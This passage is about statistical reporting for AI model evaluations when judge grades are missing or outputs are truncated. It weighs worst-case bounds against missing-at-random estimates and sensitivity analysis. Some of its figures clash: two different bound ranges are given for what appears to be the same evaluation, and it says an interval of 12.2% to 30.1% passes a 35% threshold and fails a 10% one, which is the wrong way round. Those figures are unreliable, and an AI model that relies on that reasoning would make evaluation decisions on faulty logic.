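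Evaluators can also test whether a ranking holds when they handle problem cases differently. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* compared two fine-tuned models with and without truncated responses. Granite-4.1-8B led in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and metric, but under a rule fixed for the whole pipeline, the comparison did not separate the models on any metric. The paper calls its choice of Granite a "lean", partly because that choice depended on truncated outputs from the other model.

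### Are worst-case bounds too wide to be useful?

The usual complaint about bounds is that they are too wide, which is why Cochran gave them up. *Causal Inference* (2017), a review of methods for missing data, says that bounds in a related class of problems are often too wide to be useful in practice. If a developer's threshold is 20%, reporting a score "between 12.2% and 30.1%" doesn't help much with the decision, because the score could be on either side of the threshold.

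*Instrumental Variables* (2014) accepts that bounds are principled, but warns that reporting only bounds can leave out relevant information, because two very different data sets may have the same bounds. Suppose a second evaluation also has 74 successes, 366 failures and 60 missing grades, but the grades are missing because the budget ran out partway through a shuffled queue. Its bounds are also 14.8% to 26.8%. But the random order is a good reason to believe its complete-case estimate of 16.8%, while we have no comparable reason to believe either 16.8% or 18.0% for the first evaluation.

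The width of worst-case bounds comes from the missing grades, not from a fault in the method. A narrower interval requires an assumption about those grades, and if the assumption is wrong, the extra precision is false. Worst-case bounds also settle some decisions without any argument about the judge. With an interval of 12.2% to 30.1%, the model passes a 35% threshold and fails a 10% one whatever the missing grades would have been.

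Critics of worst-case bounds are right when evaluators know why grades are missing, because the widest possible range ignores good evidence such as a randomised queue or a completed audit. The bounds are appropriate when nobody knows the cause, or when the most plausible cause is the harmfulness of the output. If the decision threshold then falls inside the bounds, the decision depends on the missing grades, and evaluators should say so. Reporting the missing-at-random (MAR) estimate beside the bounds, with the tipping point at which the decision would change, shows readers how much the result depends on the MAR assumption.

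Sensitivity analysis can also support a conclusion. When Higgins and colleagues applied a range of assumptions to trials of haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia, the overall conclusion still held.

Rare harms are the hardest case for bounds. If the threshold is a 1% attack success rate and 5 of 500 grades are missing, the upper bound reaches the threshold even when every graded attack failed. Grading those five outputs by hand usually takes less work than defending an assumption about them.
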